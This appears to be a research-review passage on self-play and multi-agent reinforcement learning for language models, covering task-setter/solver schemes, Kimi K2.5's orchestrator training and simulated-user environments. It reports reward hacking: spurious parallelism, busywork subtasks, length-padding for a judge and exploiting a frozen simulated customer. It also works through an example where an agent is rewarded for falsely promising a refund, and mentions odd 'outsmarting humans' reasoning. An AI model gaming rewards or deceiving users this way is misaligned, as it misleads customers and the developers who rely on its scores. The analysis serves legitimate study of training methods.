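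The four models in the SPICE experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their average scores across mathematics and general reasoning rose by 5.7 to 11.9 points. To test whether both the question setter and the solver were improving, Liu and colleagues paired later versions of each with an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the setter's questions became harder, and success on the early setter's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. SPICE also beat a version in which a frozen 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, so adapting to the solver helped more than using a much larger setter.

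Meta researchers also applied the template to software repair in Self-play SWE-RL, where one role plants bugs and the other fixes them. Google DeepMind's eva project (2024) used asymmetric self-play for alignment, with one role writing prompts and the other answering them. Zhao and colleagues point out that eva depends on a learned reward model, which they consider too unreliable for reasoning tasks.

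Researchers at two frontier developers have built and tested co-trained task-setters. This makes internal trials on larger models plausible, but research groups at these companies publish many methods that never reach a product.

### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these systems need answers that a program can check. In 2026, two groups extended self-play to essays, medical advice and other open-ended work by having a model write a rubric (a list of marking criteria) for each task.

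*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, Cornell University, 2026) describes a system called POP. A 7-billion-parameter model reads a document, writes a task based on it, answers the task many times, drafts a rubric with the document in view and grades the answers. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best answers to each task over the worst. POP trains only the answering role, in a single pass over about 1,400 to 2,700 tasks, so its roles are not co-trained. The instruction-tuned version gained 0.8 points on medical questions, 2.8 on creative writing and 3.7 on general requests.

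*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trains the setter as well. The setter and the solver are separate models that can both search Wikipedia, and a frozen copy of the starting model writes the rubrics and grades the answers. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved by 5.4 to 10.4 points across eight benchmarks. Two of them outperformed versions trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, and the third came within half a point. With a frozen setter, improvement stopped after the first round.

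SCOPE needed several safeguards. Without a check that each task related to its document, the setter produced generic tasks that earned reward. Without a length penalty, the solver's answers kept getting longer, because the judge tended to score long answers higher. Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient during training, but the grading also never improves. In the later *J-Zero* (2026), the judge evolves along with the setter and solver.

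### Why the gains fade

A setter tends to return to tasks that have earned it rewards before. Even without training as setters, language models write tasks with limited variety. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models for 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. GPT-5.5's set contained the equivalent of about 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4's about 12, while a sample of 175 instructions from an existing collection contained 20. Prompts that drew on the whole collection raised the number to 29.

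Self-play methods keep tasks varied in several ways, and removing these measures lowers scores. R-Zero reduces the setter's reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch, and without this penalty its mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Absolute Zero shows the setter some of its past tasks and prompts it to write different ones. With a fixed prompt instead, its overall average fell from 46.8 to 43.8.

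The rewards can also be wrong. In R-Zero, the solver's majority vote, which supplied the labels, became less reliable as the questions became harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were correct after the first round and 63% after the third. A second check, on a separate sample and against Gemini's answers, gave 71% and 49%, so by the third round the solver may have been learning wrong answers to roughly half the questions.

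A model can be consistently wrong, so discarding questions on which the solver's answers disagree does not solve this problem. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, computes the correct answers with a program and so can measure how often a majority vote would be wrong. The vote was wrong for 57% of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For 21% of the smaller model's questions, all eight attempts gave the same wrong answer.

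Model judges have their own weaknesses. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. Without a rubric, nine models chose the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, which is about chance or worse. With a rubric, they chose it between 64% and 84% of the time.

R-Zero's gains eventually reversed. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, and a 4-billion-parameter model after the third, before dropping sharply. When one model played both roles, it peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that the decline also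 comes from a more general loss of diversity when a model trains only on its own output.

SCOPE did not collapse in the three rounds reported, but its weakest model's gains shrank from 6.5 points in the first round to 2.1 in the second and 1.8 in the third. SPIN's gains shrank similarly. Absolute Zero is more encouraging, since after 200 steps its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tasks like those they had trained on.

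Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, including one about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. These may have come from the human text the model was trained on, and a few examples are not enough to show that self-play caused them.

### Does self-play need new information?

SPICE gives two reasons why a closed loop stalls. A model that writes its own answers trains on its own errors, and a setter that has only the solver's information soon runs out of ways to challenge it. Another group, Liu and others (2026), argued more generally that self-play keeps improving a model only if the tasks expose it to information it can learn, and that more data alone is not enough. Kwan and colleagues adopt this argument.

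Kwan and colleagues express this as two conditions. For a document d, a task q based on it and a rubric G,

I(q; d) > 0 and I(G; d | q) > 0

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first condition requires the task to depend on the document, and the second requires the rubric to contain something from the document that the task does not give away. Suppose the document explains why a certain bridge closed. "Explain why bridges matter" fails the first condition because almost any document could have prompted it. A question that already states the cause fails the second if the rubric asks only for that cause. "Why did this bridge close?" meets both. Once the solver can answer such questions, the gap disappears and the setter has to find new ones, which would explain why SCOPE stalled with a frozen setter.

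These conditions are easy to meet, however. A question about a serial number buried in the document meets both, but it teaches the solver little beyond how to look things up. If a question meets both conditions, the solver is missing something, but learning it may not help with other tasks.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two randomly initialized models and no documents. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language, and the learner practises predicting the programs' output byte by byte. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but this would have rewarded random bytes, which are as hard to predict as possible and contain nothing to learn.

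They instead reward a program if learning from its output would move the learner's weights in the same direction as its recent progress. A program that the learner has mastered would barely change the weights, and random output would change them in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward. This reward is meant to measure learnability directly, whereas the setter's reward in R-Zero uses difficulty as a proxy.

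The learner never trained on natural data, yet it became steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech as computation increased. Programs drawn at random from the same language improved its predictions much more slowly. By round 512, the generator had written a program that produced the Fibonacci sequence, while the researchers found none among 164 million random programs. But data from a hand-designed artificial grammar worked better than self-play for text and code, and the researchers used some natural data to choose their training settings. They call the work a proof of concept.

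The result from Cowsik and colleagues shows that "new" needs careful definition, though they were not replying to the argument about learnable information. The rules of Go fit in a short program, so in one sense AlphaZero's games contained no information beyond the rules. But working out what follows from the rules takes an enormous amount of computation, and a trained network stores the results. Self-play can create this sort of knowledge from computation alone. It cannot discover facts about the world, such as when a bridge closed, and Cowsik and colleagues agree that those have to come from outside.

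This distinction fits much of the evidence. Absolute Zero runs programs in Python to find out what they do, the rules of a game determine who won, and SPICE and SCOPE draw facts from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains a setter and a solver in turns, relies on an external search environment. R-Zero relies only on the solver's own vote, and its performance collapsed. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

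### From small models to production

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Reported training | Which parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 8 billion | 400 steps on eight H100 chips | Both players |
| Absolute Zero | 14 billion | More than 200 steps | Setter and solver |
| R-Zero | 8 billion | 15 setter and 45 solver steps | Setter and solver |
| Language Self-Play | 3 billion | At least 1,500 rounds | Setter and solver |
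| SPICE | 8 billion | 640 steps | Setter and solver |
| POP | 7 billion | One pass over up to 2,700 tasks | Solver only |
| SCOPE | 8 billion | 60 steps for each role | Setter and solver |
| Zero-data pretraining | Under 25 million | Up to 34 billion tokens | Generator and learner |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open-weight model from 2025 that Zhao and colleagues mention, has 671 billion parameters, 48 times as many as the largest model in the table. SPIRAL's eight chips are a tiny fraction of those available to a frontier developer. The experiments produced research models, and none of these papers names a commercial model trained with its method.

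The effect of these methods at frontier scale is hard to predict. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, and R-Zero's collapse came later in larger models, which are both reasons to try the methods on larger models still. But SPIRAL helped much less with models that already had post-training, and SCOPE's strongest starting model gained the least. Frontier models are both very large and extensively trained, and none of these experiments separates the effects of size and training at close to that scale. Kwan and colleagues argue that self-play matters most for models that have already absorbed the available human data, in which case frontier developers would have the most to gain.

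A simpler alternative is for developers to have a frozen model write a large pool of problems, test the current solver on each one, and keep those it solves some of the time. This provides tasks of middling difficulty without training a second model, which might collapse or exploit its reward. SPICE and SCOPE are evidence that a task-setter that learns does better than a frozen one, but neither compared it with a very large, regularly filtered pool written by a frontier model. Until someone publishes that comparison, the small-model results give good reason to expect that frontier developers have tried co-trained task-setters, but only weak reason to think they kept using them.

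## Training models to direct teams of agents

Developers also run language models in teams, where an orchestrator divides a task and subagents carry out the parts. The members share a goal, so none of them gains by obstructing another, as a rival in a game might. But a shared goal makes it hard to assign credit, because when the team fails, the training algorithm has to determine which member should change.

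### Who gets the credit?

Suppose four models each repair one part of the program that miscalculates shipping costs, and the hidden tests pass only if all four repairs are right. If each model gets its part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the team passes 66% of the time. In the attempts that fail, 71% of the repairs are still correct. If a training algorithm gave every model the team's score, most of the repairs it penalized would therefore be correct.

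The members can still learn from that score, because it is higher on average when a member's own work is right. A member's team passes 73% of the time when that member's repair is right and never when it is wrong. With 20 members of the same reliability, the team passes only 14% of the time when that member's repair is right, and still never when it is wrong. As the team grows, each member's work makes less difference to the score, so it takes more attempts to detect that difference.

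The problem is harder if all the agents learn at once, because each is adapting to partners whose behavior is also changing. It is also harder because a subagent can do its job perfectly and still contribute nothing if the orchestrator assigned it the wrong job.

### Experiments that train every role

One approach is to compare attempts separately for each role. Training usually compares each attempt with the group's average, which works because all the attempts answer the same prompt. In a team, the prompts soon diverge. By the second turn, a programmer agent may be responding to different test results in every rollout, so a poor score may only mean that it faced a harder situation.

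Yujie Zhao and colleagues (2025) address this in *Stronger Together* with AT-GRPO, which forms a separate group for each agent and each turn. At a given turn, the programmer agent writes several candidate answers to the same prompt. The algorithm scores them, compares them only with one another, and continues the rollout from the best one, then repeats the process for the next role. Each candidate's score combines a reward for the team's progress with one for the role's own job, so a tester can earn credit for a good test even if the programmer's code fails it. The roles can share one set of weights or each have their own.

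On long-horizon planning tasks, single-agent RL reached between 14% and 47% accuracy, while teams trained with AT-GRPO reached between 96% and 99.5%. The average gains were much smaller on coding (3.9 to 7.6%) and mathematics (9 to 17.9%). Training a team can therefore make a very large difference on a suitable task, but the coding result is probably a better guide to what a developer could expect on everyday work.

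*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains models to improve one another's answers through discussion. Several models first answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over further rounds. A verifier scores the results. To assign credit within the discussion, Park and colleagues add incentives for correcting mistakes and for persuading others of a correct answer. A model loses reward if it gives up a right answer to agree with partners who are wrong.

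Training a single model in this setting was not enough to produce good collaboration, but training the models together improved their joint performance, including on kinds of problems they had not trained on. This is evidence for co-training, because what a model should say in a discussion depends on whether its partners can recognize a good argument.

Both methods rely on extra scoring. AT-GRPO needs a useful score for each role at each turn, and MAPoRL needs a verifier that can judge the answers in a discussion. AT-GRPO also has to generate and score several candidates for each role at every turn. Two roles, four turns and four candidates require 32 samples per rollout. A team that takes 1,500 steps in total would require 6,000 samples at four candidates per step.

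### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

The most detailed public account of team training in a model near the frontier comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the biggest model in the self-play experiments above, though only 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot compared it with the leading closed models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. K2.5 builds on *Kimi K2* (2025), whose training already included real and synthetic environments.

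The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The model being trained is the orchestrator, which has its usual tools plus tools for creating subagents and assigning tasks to them. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training. They search, read and write as instructed, then return their results. RL updates only the orchestrator's weights and treats the subagents' results as it would a web page or a program's output.

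Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is the difficulty of assigning credit, since a right or wrong final answer does not show which subagents did their jobs. The second is stability, which Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* explains by comparing the system to a football team in which only the coach is learning. If all the players changed tactics at once, the team would fall into chaos.

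The same page overstates the benefit of freezing the players when it says that all the credit and blame then clearly belong to the coach. In the shipping example, an orchestrator that divides the work perfectly among four helpers, each 90% reliable, will still fail about a third of the time, and training will penalize some of its good decisions. Freezing does keep the helpers' pattern of errors stable, so the orchestrator can learn to compensate for them, for example by having a second subagent check important results.

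Freezing the subagents also doesn't settle which of the orchestrator's own decisions deserve credit. PARL builds on the RL algorithm that Moonshot used for the rest of K2.5's training, which compares each whole attempt with the average for its group. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a good decision to split a search in two and a bad decision to trust one of the results are encouraged or discouraged together. Training can separate them only over many attempts.

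Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents at first and larger ones later, which saved computation. The subagents therefore changed during training, although they were not themselves trained. In the published tests, the subagents were based on K2.5 itself, so they differed somewhat from those the orchestrator had trained with.

Frozen subagents never learn to be better team members, but this probably matters less for K2.5 than for MAPoRL. A K2.5 subagent receives an instruction, uses tools, and returns a result without talking to the other subagents, which is close to what a model practises in ordinary single-agent RL. In MAPoRL, models have to argue with their peers, a skill they can hardly learn alone.

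### Bonuses for delegating

An orchestrator that has never delegated is likely to be bad at it. Its first attempts may do worse than working alone, in which case training would teach it to stop trying. Moonshot calls this outcome serial collapse. The PARL reward includes two temporary bonuses to prevent it and a related failure:

r_PARL = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the whole task went. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

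The second bonus is there because an orchestrator can easily exploit the first, collecting r_parallel by launching many subagents that have nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. Moonshot does not publish the values of λ₁ and λ₂ or exact formulas for the bonuses, so the following example of how they work together uses invented numbers and assumes that every component runs from 0 to 1.

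| Strategy | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Total with λ₁ = 0.3, λ₂ = 0 | Total with both at 0.3 | Total with both at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Launches pointless subagents | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Divides the task sensibly but clumsily | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Divides the task skilfully | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.70 |

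Early in training, the orchestrator can manage only the first three strategies. Suppose it tries each once. Without bonuses, the average reward is 0.40. Working alone scores above the average and becomes more common, while clumsy delegation does not. With only the first bonus, launching pointless subagents earns the highest reward. With both bonuses, the average is 0.65 and only clumsy delegation scores above it, so the orchestrator gets the practice it needs to learn the strategy in the fourth row.

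Moonshot lowers both λs to zero over the course of training. By the end, the reward depends only on the result, so an orchestrator that still does better alone on some task is rewarded for working alone. Lowering the λs also fixes a weakness in the second bonus. Trivial subtasks are easy to finish, so an orchestrator could raise r_parallel and r_finish together by handing out busywork. In the example, perfect scores on both bonuses and 0.3 on the task would earn 0.90, more than the honest but clumsy strategy.

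### Counting critical steps

RL environments commonly limit the number of steps a model can take. Moonshot also changed which steps count toward that limit. It counts critical steps, an idea borrowed from the scheduling of computer programs, where the longest chain of dependent operations determines the running time. If every subagent's steps counted, splitting a job among ten subagents would save nothing.

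A rollout consists of stages, numbered t = 1 to T. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that run in parallel. The count is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, normally one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Of the subagents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps adds to the total.

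Suppose that a rollout has three stages, with one orchestrator step in each. The orchestrator looks up what the task requires in the first stage, launches four subagents in the second, and writes the answer in the third. The subagents take 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps. The agents take 63 steps in all, but only the orchestrator's 3 and the longest-running subagent's 30 are critical, for a total of 33. If the orchestrator had divided the subagents' 60 steps evenly, each subagent would have taken 15 and the critical total would have been 18.

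The orchestrator can also reach 18 by splitting only the 30-step job between two subagents, so that the five subagents take 8, 10, 12, 15 and 15 steps. Splitting the 12-step job instead would leave the total at 33. Adding a sixth subagent with an unnecessary 5-step job would not change the total either. The measure therefore rewards an orchestrator for finding the bottleneck, but not for adding subagents. With a limit of 20 critical steps, neither a lone agent nor a team with the original uneven split could finish this task.

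Critical steps measure time rather than total work, so a team that takes 600 steps scores the same as one that takes 60 if their slowest members take equally long. Customers pay for the extra work. According to Moonshot AI, an Agent Swarm task uses several times as much credit as a regular agent task.

The training tasks also encouraged the model to work in parallel. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits. Some require searching many independent sources, and others require several lines of reasoning that are combined only at the end. Moonshot also included tasks that involve analyzing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. As training progressed, accuracy and the average degree of parallelism both rose.

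### What the team added

Moonshot tested K2.5 alone and as the head of a team of agents, a setup it calls Agent Swarm. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires gathering many pieces of information from different sources, K2.5 scored 72.8% alone and 79.0% with a team. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.2% alone. The scores are item-level F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the model found.

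The gain in speed was larger. The team reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. Between targets of 30% and 70%, the single agent's running time increased from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a fixed reference time, while the team's increased from 0.6 to 1.6 times the same reference.

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with its team | Gain in points |
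|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 72.7–72.8% | 79.0% | about 6 |
| BrowseComp, single agent keeps its full history | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, single agent clears its history when full | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| Moonshot's own Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult research questions, the size of the gain depends on how the single agent handles its context window, which limits how much text it can hold at once. The single agent scored 60.6% when a task that outgrew the window counted as a failure, and 74.9% when Moonshot let it discard its history and continue. Most of the team's 17.8-point gain over the first score therefore seems to come from better use of memory, which discarding history also provides. A team eases the memory problem because each subagent keeps its own notes and returns only the relevant results. The Swarm Bench gain is large,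 but Moonshot designed that test around work that suits a team, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a later version of the help page, gives very different BrowseComp figures: 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a team, with about 40% fewer critical steps. It does not explain what limits applied. The technical report's figures are better to use because their set-up is documented.

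None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, because they test the same trained model with and without a team of subagents. To measure what PARL contributed, Moonshot would have to give the same subagents to a version of K2.5 trained without it. The rise in accuracy during training suggests that PARL helped, at least on the training tasks. But an untrained orchestrator would presumably also have produced some of the improvement over a single agent, because more agents were doing more work.

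### From K2.5 to K3

At launch, K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents making 1,500 tool calls, according to Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K2.5*. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, raised those limits to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 calls. At those limits, K2.5 averages about 15 calls per subagent and K2.6 about 13, so the higher total comes from larger teams, not longer average assignments. A single subagent could do far more than the average, since Moonshot allowed each one up to 100 steps in its BrowseComp and WideSearch tests of K2.5.

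Moonshot AI has published much less about how it trained K2.6 to do this. It credits PARL with extending K2.6 from single tasks to teamwork, and repeats the explanation of frozen subagents and temporary bonuses. This is good evidence that PARL contributed to a second release, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot ran PARL again on K2.6 with teams of 300 or whether K2.6 mostly inherited the skill from K2.5.

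The evidence is less direct for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. By August, Moonshot AI listed K3 as the model behind Agent Swarm and still described the product as using PARL, which trains only the orchestrator. That description covers the product's method in general and does not specifically address K3's training. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), includes a demonstration in which more than 20 subagents helped to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events, but it does not explain how the model learned to direct them.

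Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), summarizes the post-training as RL across general, agentic and coding tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. Its abstract mentions neither PARL nor subagents. Drawing on the body of the report, codepointer explains in the software engineering newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the software around the model during RL consisted of interchangeable modules, including ones for tools, instructions, memory and subagents. Moonshot varied the combination between groups of tasks and could reproduce other companies' coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

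So K3 probably worked with subagents during at least part of its training. The newsletter's list of software modules doesn't show which models served as subagents or whether their steps were also used to update the model. The subagents could have been frozen checkpoints, as in K2.5. They could also have been copies of the current model. Training might then have used their steps as well as the orchestrator's, which would make it co-training with shared weights.

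According to codepointer, Moonshot used RL to train nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three task areas and three levels of effort, and then combined their abilities in a single model in the final stage. The nine versions act as teachers, and the final model is the student. The student writes its own answers, and its reward for each token depends on how much probability the matching teacher assigns to that token compared with the student. The teachers count as part of the scoring rule, since none of them acts during the student's rollout. If only the agentic teachers practised with subagents, the released model may have learned to lead a team partly by matching a teacher's choices, without ever being rewarded for a team's success.

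K3's results also suggest that teams may become less useful as a form of memory. K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp when it compressed its history during long tasks, and 90.4% when it kept everything in a window of a million tokens. K2.5 had scored 78.4% with a team. K3 is a stronger model in many ways, so the window accounts for only part of the improvement. But a developer with such a model has less need for subagents to store information, though they would still make the work faster.

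### Several agents, one learner

In PARL, several models act, but only the orchestrator learns and receives a reward, and the models don't compete. PARL therefore counts as multi-agent training under the loose definition but not the strict one.

It also partly meets the definition of self-play, because some of the orchestrator's partners are earlier versions of itself. The small subagents from the first phase presumably do not qualify, since they cannot be earlier checkpoints of the same trillion-parameter model. The training only slightly resembles AlphaZero's, because K2.5's subagents did not improve along with it. They stayed the same except when Moonshot replaced them, and any increase in difficulty had to come from the tasks.

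Moonshot's disclosure shows that multi-agent training, in the loose sense, shaped K2.5, a model Moonshot sold to the public. The company gives no figure for PARL's share of the training environments or of the computation. That share would also depend heavily on how it is counted. In the 63-step example, frozen subagents take 60 of the steps, so RL updates the model on only about 5% of the steps the system generates. PARL could therefore account for a large share of the RL computation but a small share of the text the model learns from.

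Training a model to direct other agents probably has a narrow effect on its social behavior. The orchestrator practices dividing work, writing instructions and deciding how far to trust a result. Because its helpers have no interests of their own, it doesn't practice bargaining or detecting a partner that is working against it. Spurious parallelism shows that even this cooperative setting can select for bad habits, but in that case the orchestrator used the other agents only as a means of exploiting the scoring rule.

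## What the technical reports of other open-weight models show

Moonshot's account of frozen subagents is unusually specific. Other developers of open-weight models write more about their RL tasks than about any other models that take part in them. When a second model appears in their reports, it usually writes a task before the rollout or grades the answer afterward. A simulated user is different because it takes part in the task itself.

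### How a simulated user works

In this kind of environment, a frozen language model plays a customer, and the model being trained (the agent) has to help. Suppose an online shop has sent a customer a blue kettle and she wants a red one. The customer model receives a persona who is impatient, answers in a few words, and knows her email address but not her order number. It also receives a hidden goal, which is to exchange the kettle if a red one can arrive by Friday and otherwise to get her £40 back.

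The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's rules and tools for looking up orders, checking stock, arranging exchanges and issuing refunds. The customer model writes first, and the agent then uses a tool or replies. The customer model reads each reply and answers in character until the customer is satisfied or the conversation reaches its length limit.

A program then compares the shop's database with the correct final state. If no red kettle can arrive before Monday, the database should show a £40 refund and no exchange. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. RL changes only the probability of the agent's own words and tool calls, because it treats the customer's messages like tool output.

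This setup can teach an agent to ask questions. Suppose the customer mentions Friday unprompted in 60% of conversations. An agent that never asks about timing will wrongly arrange an exchange in the other 40%. It can avoid these failures by asking, so training makes asking more common. However, this depends on the customer model following its instructions reliably. If it sometimes replies that any day will do, the agent fails even though it acted correctly.

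The clearest example in an open-weight developer's report is Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model. Moonshot had language models play users with different personas and communication styles, who talked over several turns with agents that used simulated tools. A judge checked each conversation against a list of criteria for the task, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to imitate the successful ones before its RL stage.

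According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its model on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with a second copy of the model playing the user. The model scored 63.8 on airline tasks, 81.1 on retail and 96.2 on telecoms. Neither copy was learning during these tests. DeepSeek adds that RL training had not included the environments from its tool-use benchmarks, so the model had learned to serve customers in some other way, possibly through ordinary practice with tools or practice with different simulated users.

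Two other developers' training environments include conversations, but the sources don't clearly identify what plays the user. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes multi-turn environments that reconstruct "user interaction patterns" from real work by employees and outside partners. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists multi-turn dialogue among the 21 environment configurations that NVIDIA used to train its Nemotron 3 Super model. Together, the configurations produced 1.2 million rollouts. The user's side of these conversations could come from a model or a recording. A recording can't answer an unexpected question, which is a good reason to use a model, but that isn't evidence that either developer did.

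### What a customer who never learns can teach

Training with a simulated user is multi-agent only in a loose sense. Each model has information the other lacks, and the result depends on both, but only the agent is trained. If the agent finds a way to fool the simulated user, it will work just as well in the next rollout.

Checking the final state of the database gives some protection against flattery, because compliments don't change an order. But the check covers only what the database records. Suppose the customer asks for a refund after the return period has ended, so the correct final state is no change at all:

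| Agent's response | Database afterwards | Reward from the final check | Customer's likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains honestly that the period has ended | No change | 1 | Low |
| Falsely promises a refund by Monday | No change | 1 | High |
| Issues a refund against the rules | Refund recorded | 0 | High |

The honest answer and the false promise earn the same reward if both end the conversation, but the honest answer may do so less often, because an honest agent may face several more rounds of argument and sometimes give in. If honesty leads to the correct state 80% of the time and the false promise 95% of the time, RL will favor the false promise, even though persuasion isn't part of the scoring rule. Flattery can also be rewarded indirectly if it makes the customer stop arguing.

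Using the customer's rating as the reward would be worse, since the lie would then score higher than the honest answer. A judge that reads the whole conversation could penalize the false promise. The developer could also extend the simulation to the following week, when the customer comes back to ask where her money is.

A customer played by a frozen model may also have weaknesses that people lack, and the agent could learn to exploit them, as Munos and colleagues' summarization model seems to have done with its frozen opponent. For example, the agent might learn that the customer always gives in after a third apology. Varying the personas helps, but if one model plays them all, they may share that weakness.

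### Tasks written by a model

The reports contain much more about model-written tasks. DeepSeek lists 85,267 agent tasks for V3.2, of which 64% had synthetic prompts. In most of that 64%, the model had to search the real web. Both the prompt and the environment were synthetic in 4,417 tasks, or 5% of the total.

An agent built these fully synthetic tasks step by step. It began with a category, such as trip planning, and collected data from the internet in a database. It then wrote tools to query the database, along with a simple task, a program to solve it and another to check the answer. The solving program had to work through the tools, so a model with the same tools could in principle succeed. The agent then made the task harder in stages, adding tools when needed. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with spending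 limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. A suitable plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check.

DeepSeek kept a task only if V3.2 solved it at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes impossible tasks but keeps easy ones. Even a task with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of passing. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a paper by researchers on Alibaba's Qwen models, describes using trial runs to remove coding tasks that were "either too difficult or too easy". RL on the remaining tasks raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of software repair in several programming languages. The researchers also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship model at the time.

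Filtering adapts the collection of tasks to what a model can do, but it doesn't train the task-writer to write different ones. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the setter learned from rewards that depended on the solver's results, whereas DeepSeek mentions no reward for V3.2's task-writing agent. This is automated data production, and calling it self-play would stretch the term even if the writer and solver are versions of one model.

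For V3.2's search tasks, one agent researched an obscure subject and wrote a question with a reference answer. Several others, including different saved versions of the model, tried to answer it. A verifying agent kept the question only if the reference answer was right and all the other answers were wrong. If four agents each had an independent 50% chance of answering correctly, only about 6% of questions with correct reference answers would survive. The process selects questions that DeepSeek's own models get wrong, but DeepSeek does not describe training the question-writer on the surviving questions. Such training would have taught it to write questions that the other agents get wrong.

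### DeepSeek trains a task-writer

By September 2026, DeepSeek was training a model to write tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training the model repeatedly to build better tasks, with "difficulty and correctness as reward signals". A task is correct if its three parts have no critical flaws and fit together, and difficult if it isn't trivial. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it measured difficulty, and whether this counts as co-training depends on that measure.

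Suppose an older model fails a task 80% of the time and the current model fails it 10% of the time. If difficulty means the older model's failure rate, the task-writer earns 0.8 and can keep producing similar tasks. If it means the current model's failure rate, the task-writer earns 0.1 and has to find something harder. Using the current model's failure rate would create the same kind of loop as in Absolute Zero, and it would make the rewards partly competitive, because the task-writer would gain when the solver failed. A judge may instead have read each task and estimated its difficulty, in which case the reward might not depend on any solver's attempts.

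Other parts of the process suggest that attempts by recent models played some role. For coding tasks, several agents try each new task, an inspector reviews their work, and a repair agent adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard. DeepSeek also re-examines a task's quality whenever a new RL run uses it. DeepSeek therefore had the information needed to reward the task-writer according to the learner's results, and it would be a little surprising if it had ignored that information. But the report does not describe such a reward.

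Despite that gap, the disclosure is important because the small-model experiments gave only weak reason to think that developers kept trained task-setters in production. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model, to set tasks. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, about 39 times as many as Absolute Zero's largest model.

How much this contributed is unknown. DeepSeek attributes essentially all its post-training gains to better synthetic data and environments, and says it did not change the training algorithm. But those data also include tasks based on public code repositories, employees' coding sessions and reported failures. Absolute Zero includes a comparison with a frozen task-writer, but DeepSeek reports no such comparison.

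### Subagents, games and other learners

*DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026), DeepSeek's flagship report, describes how the company trained separate specialist models with RL in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for one final model. Moonshot later did much the same with Kimi K3. DeepSeek's account of this post-training includes no simulated users, games or subagents.

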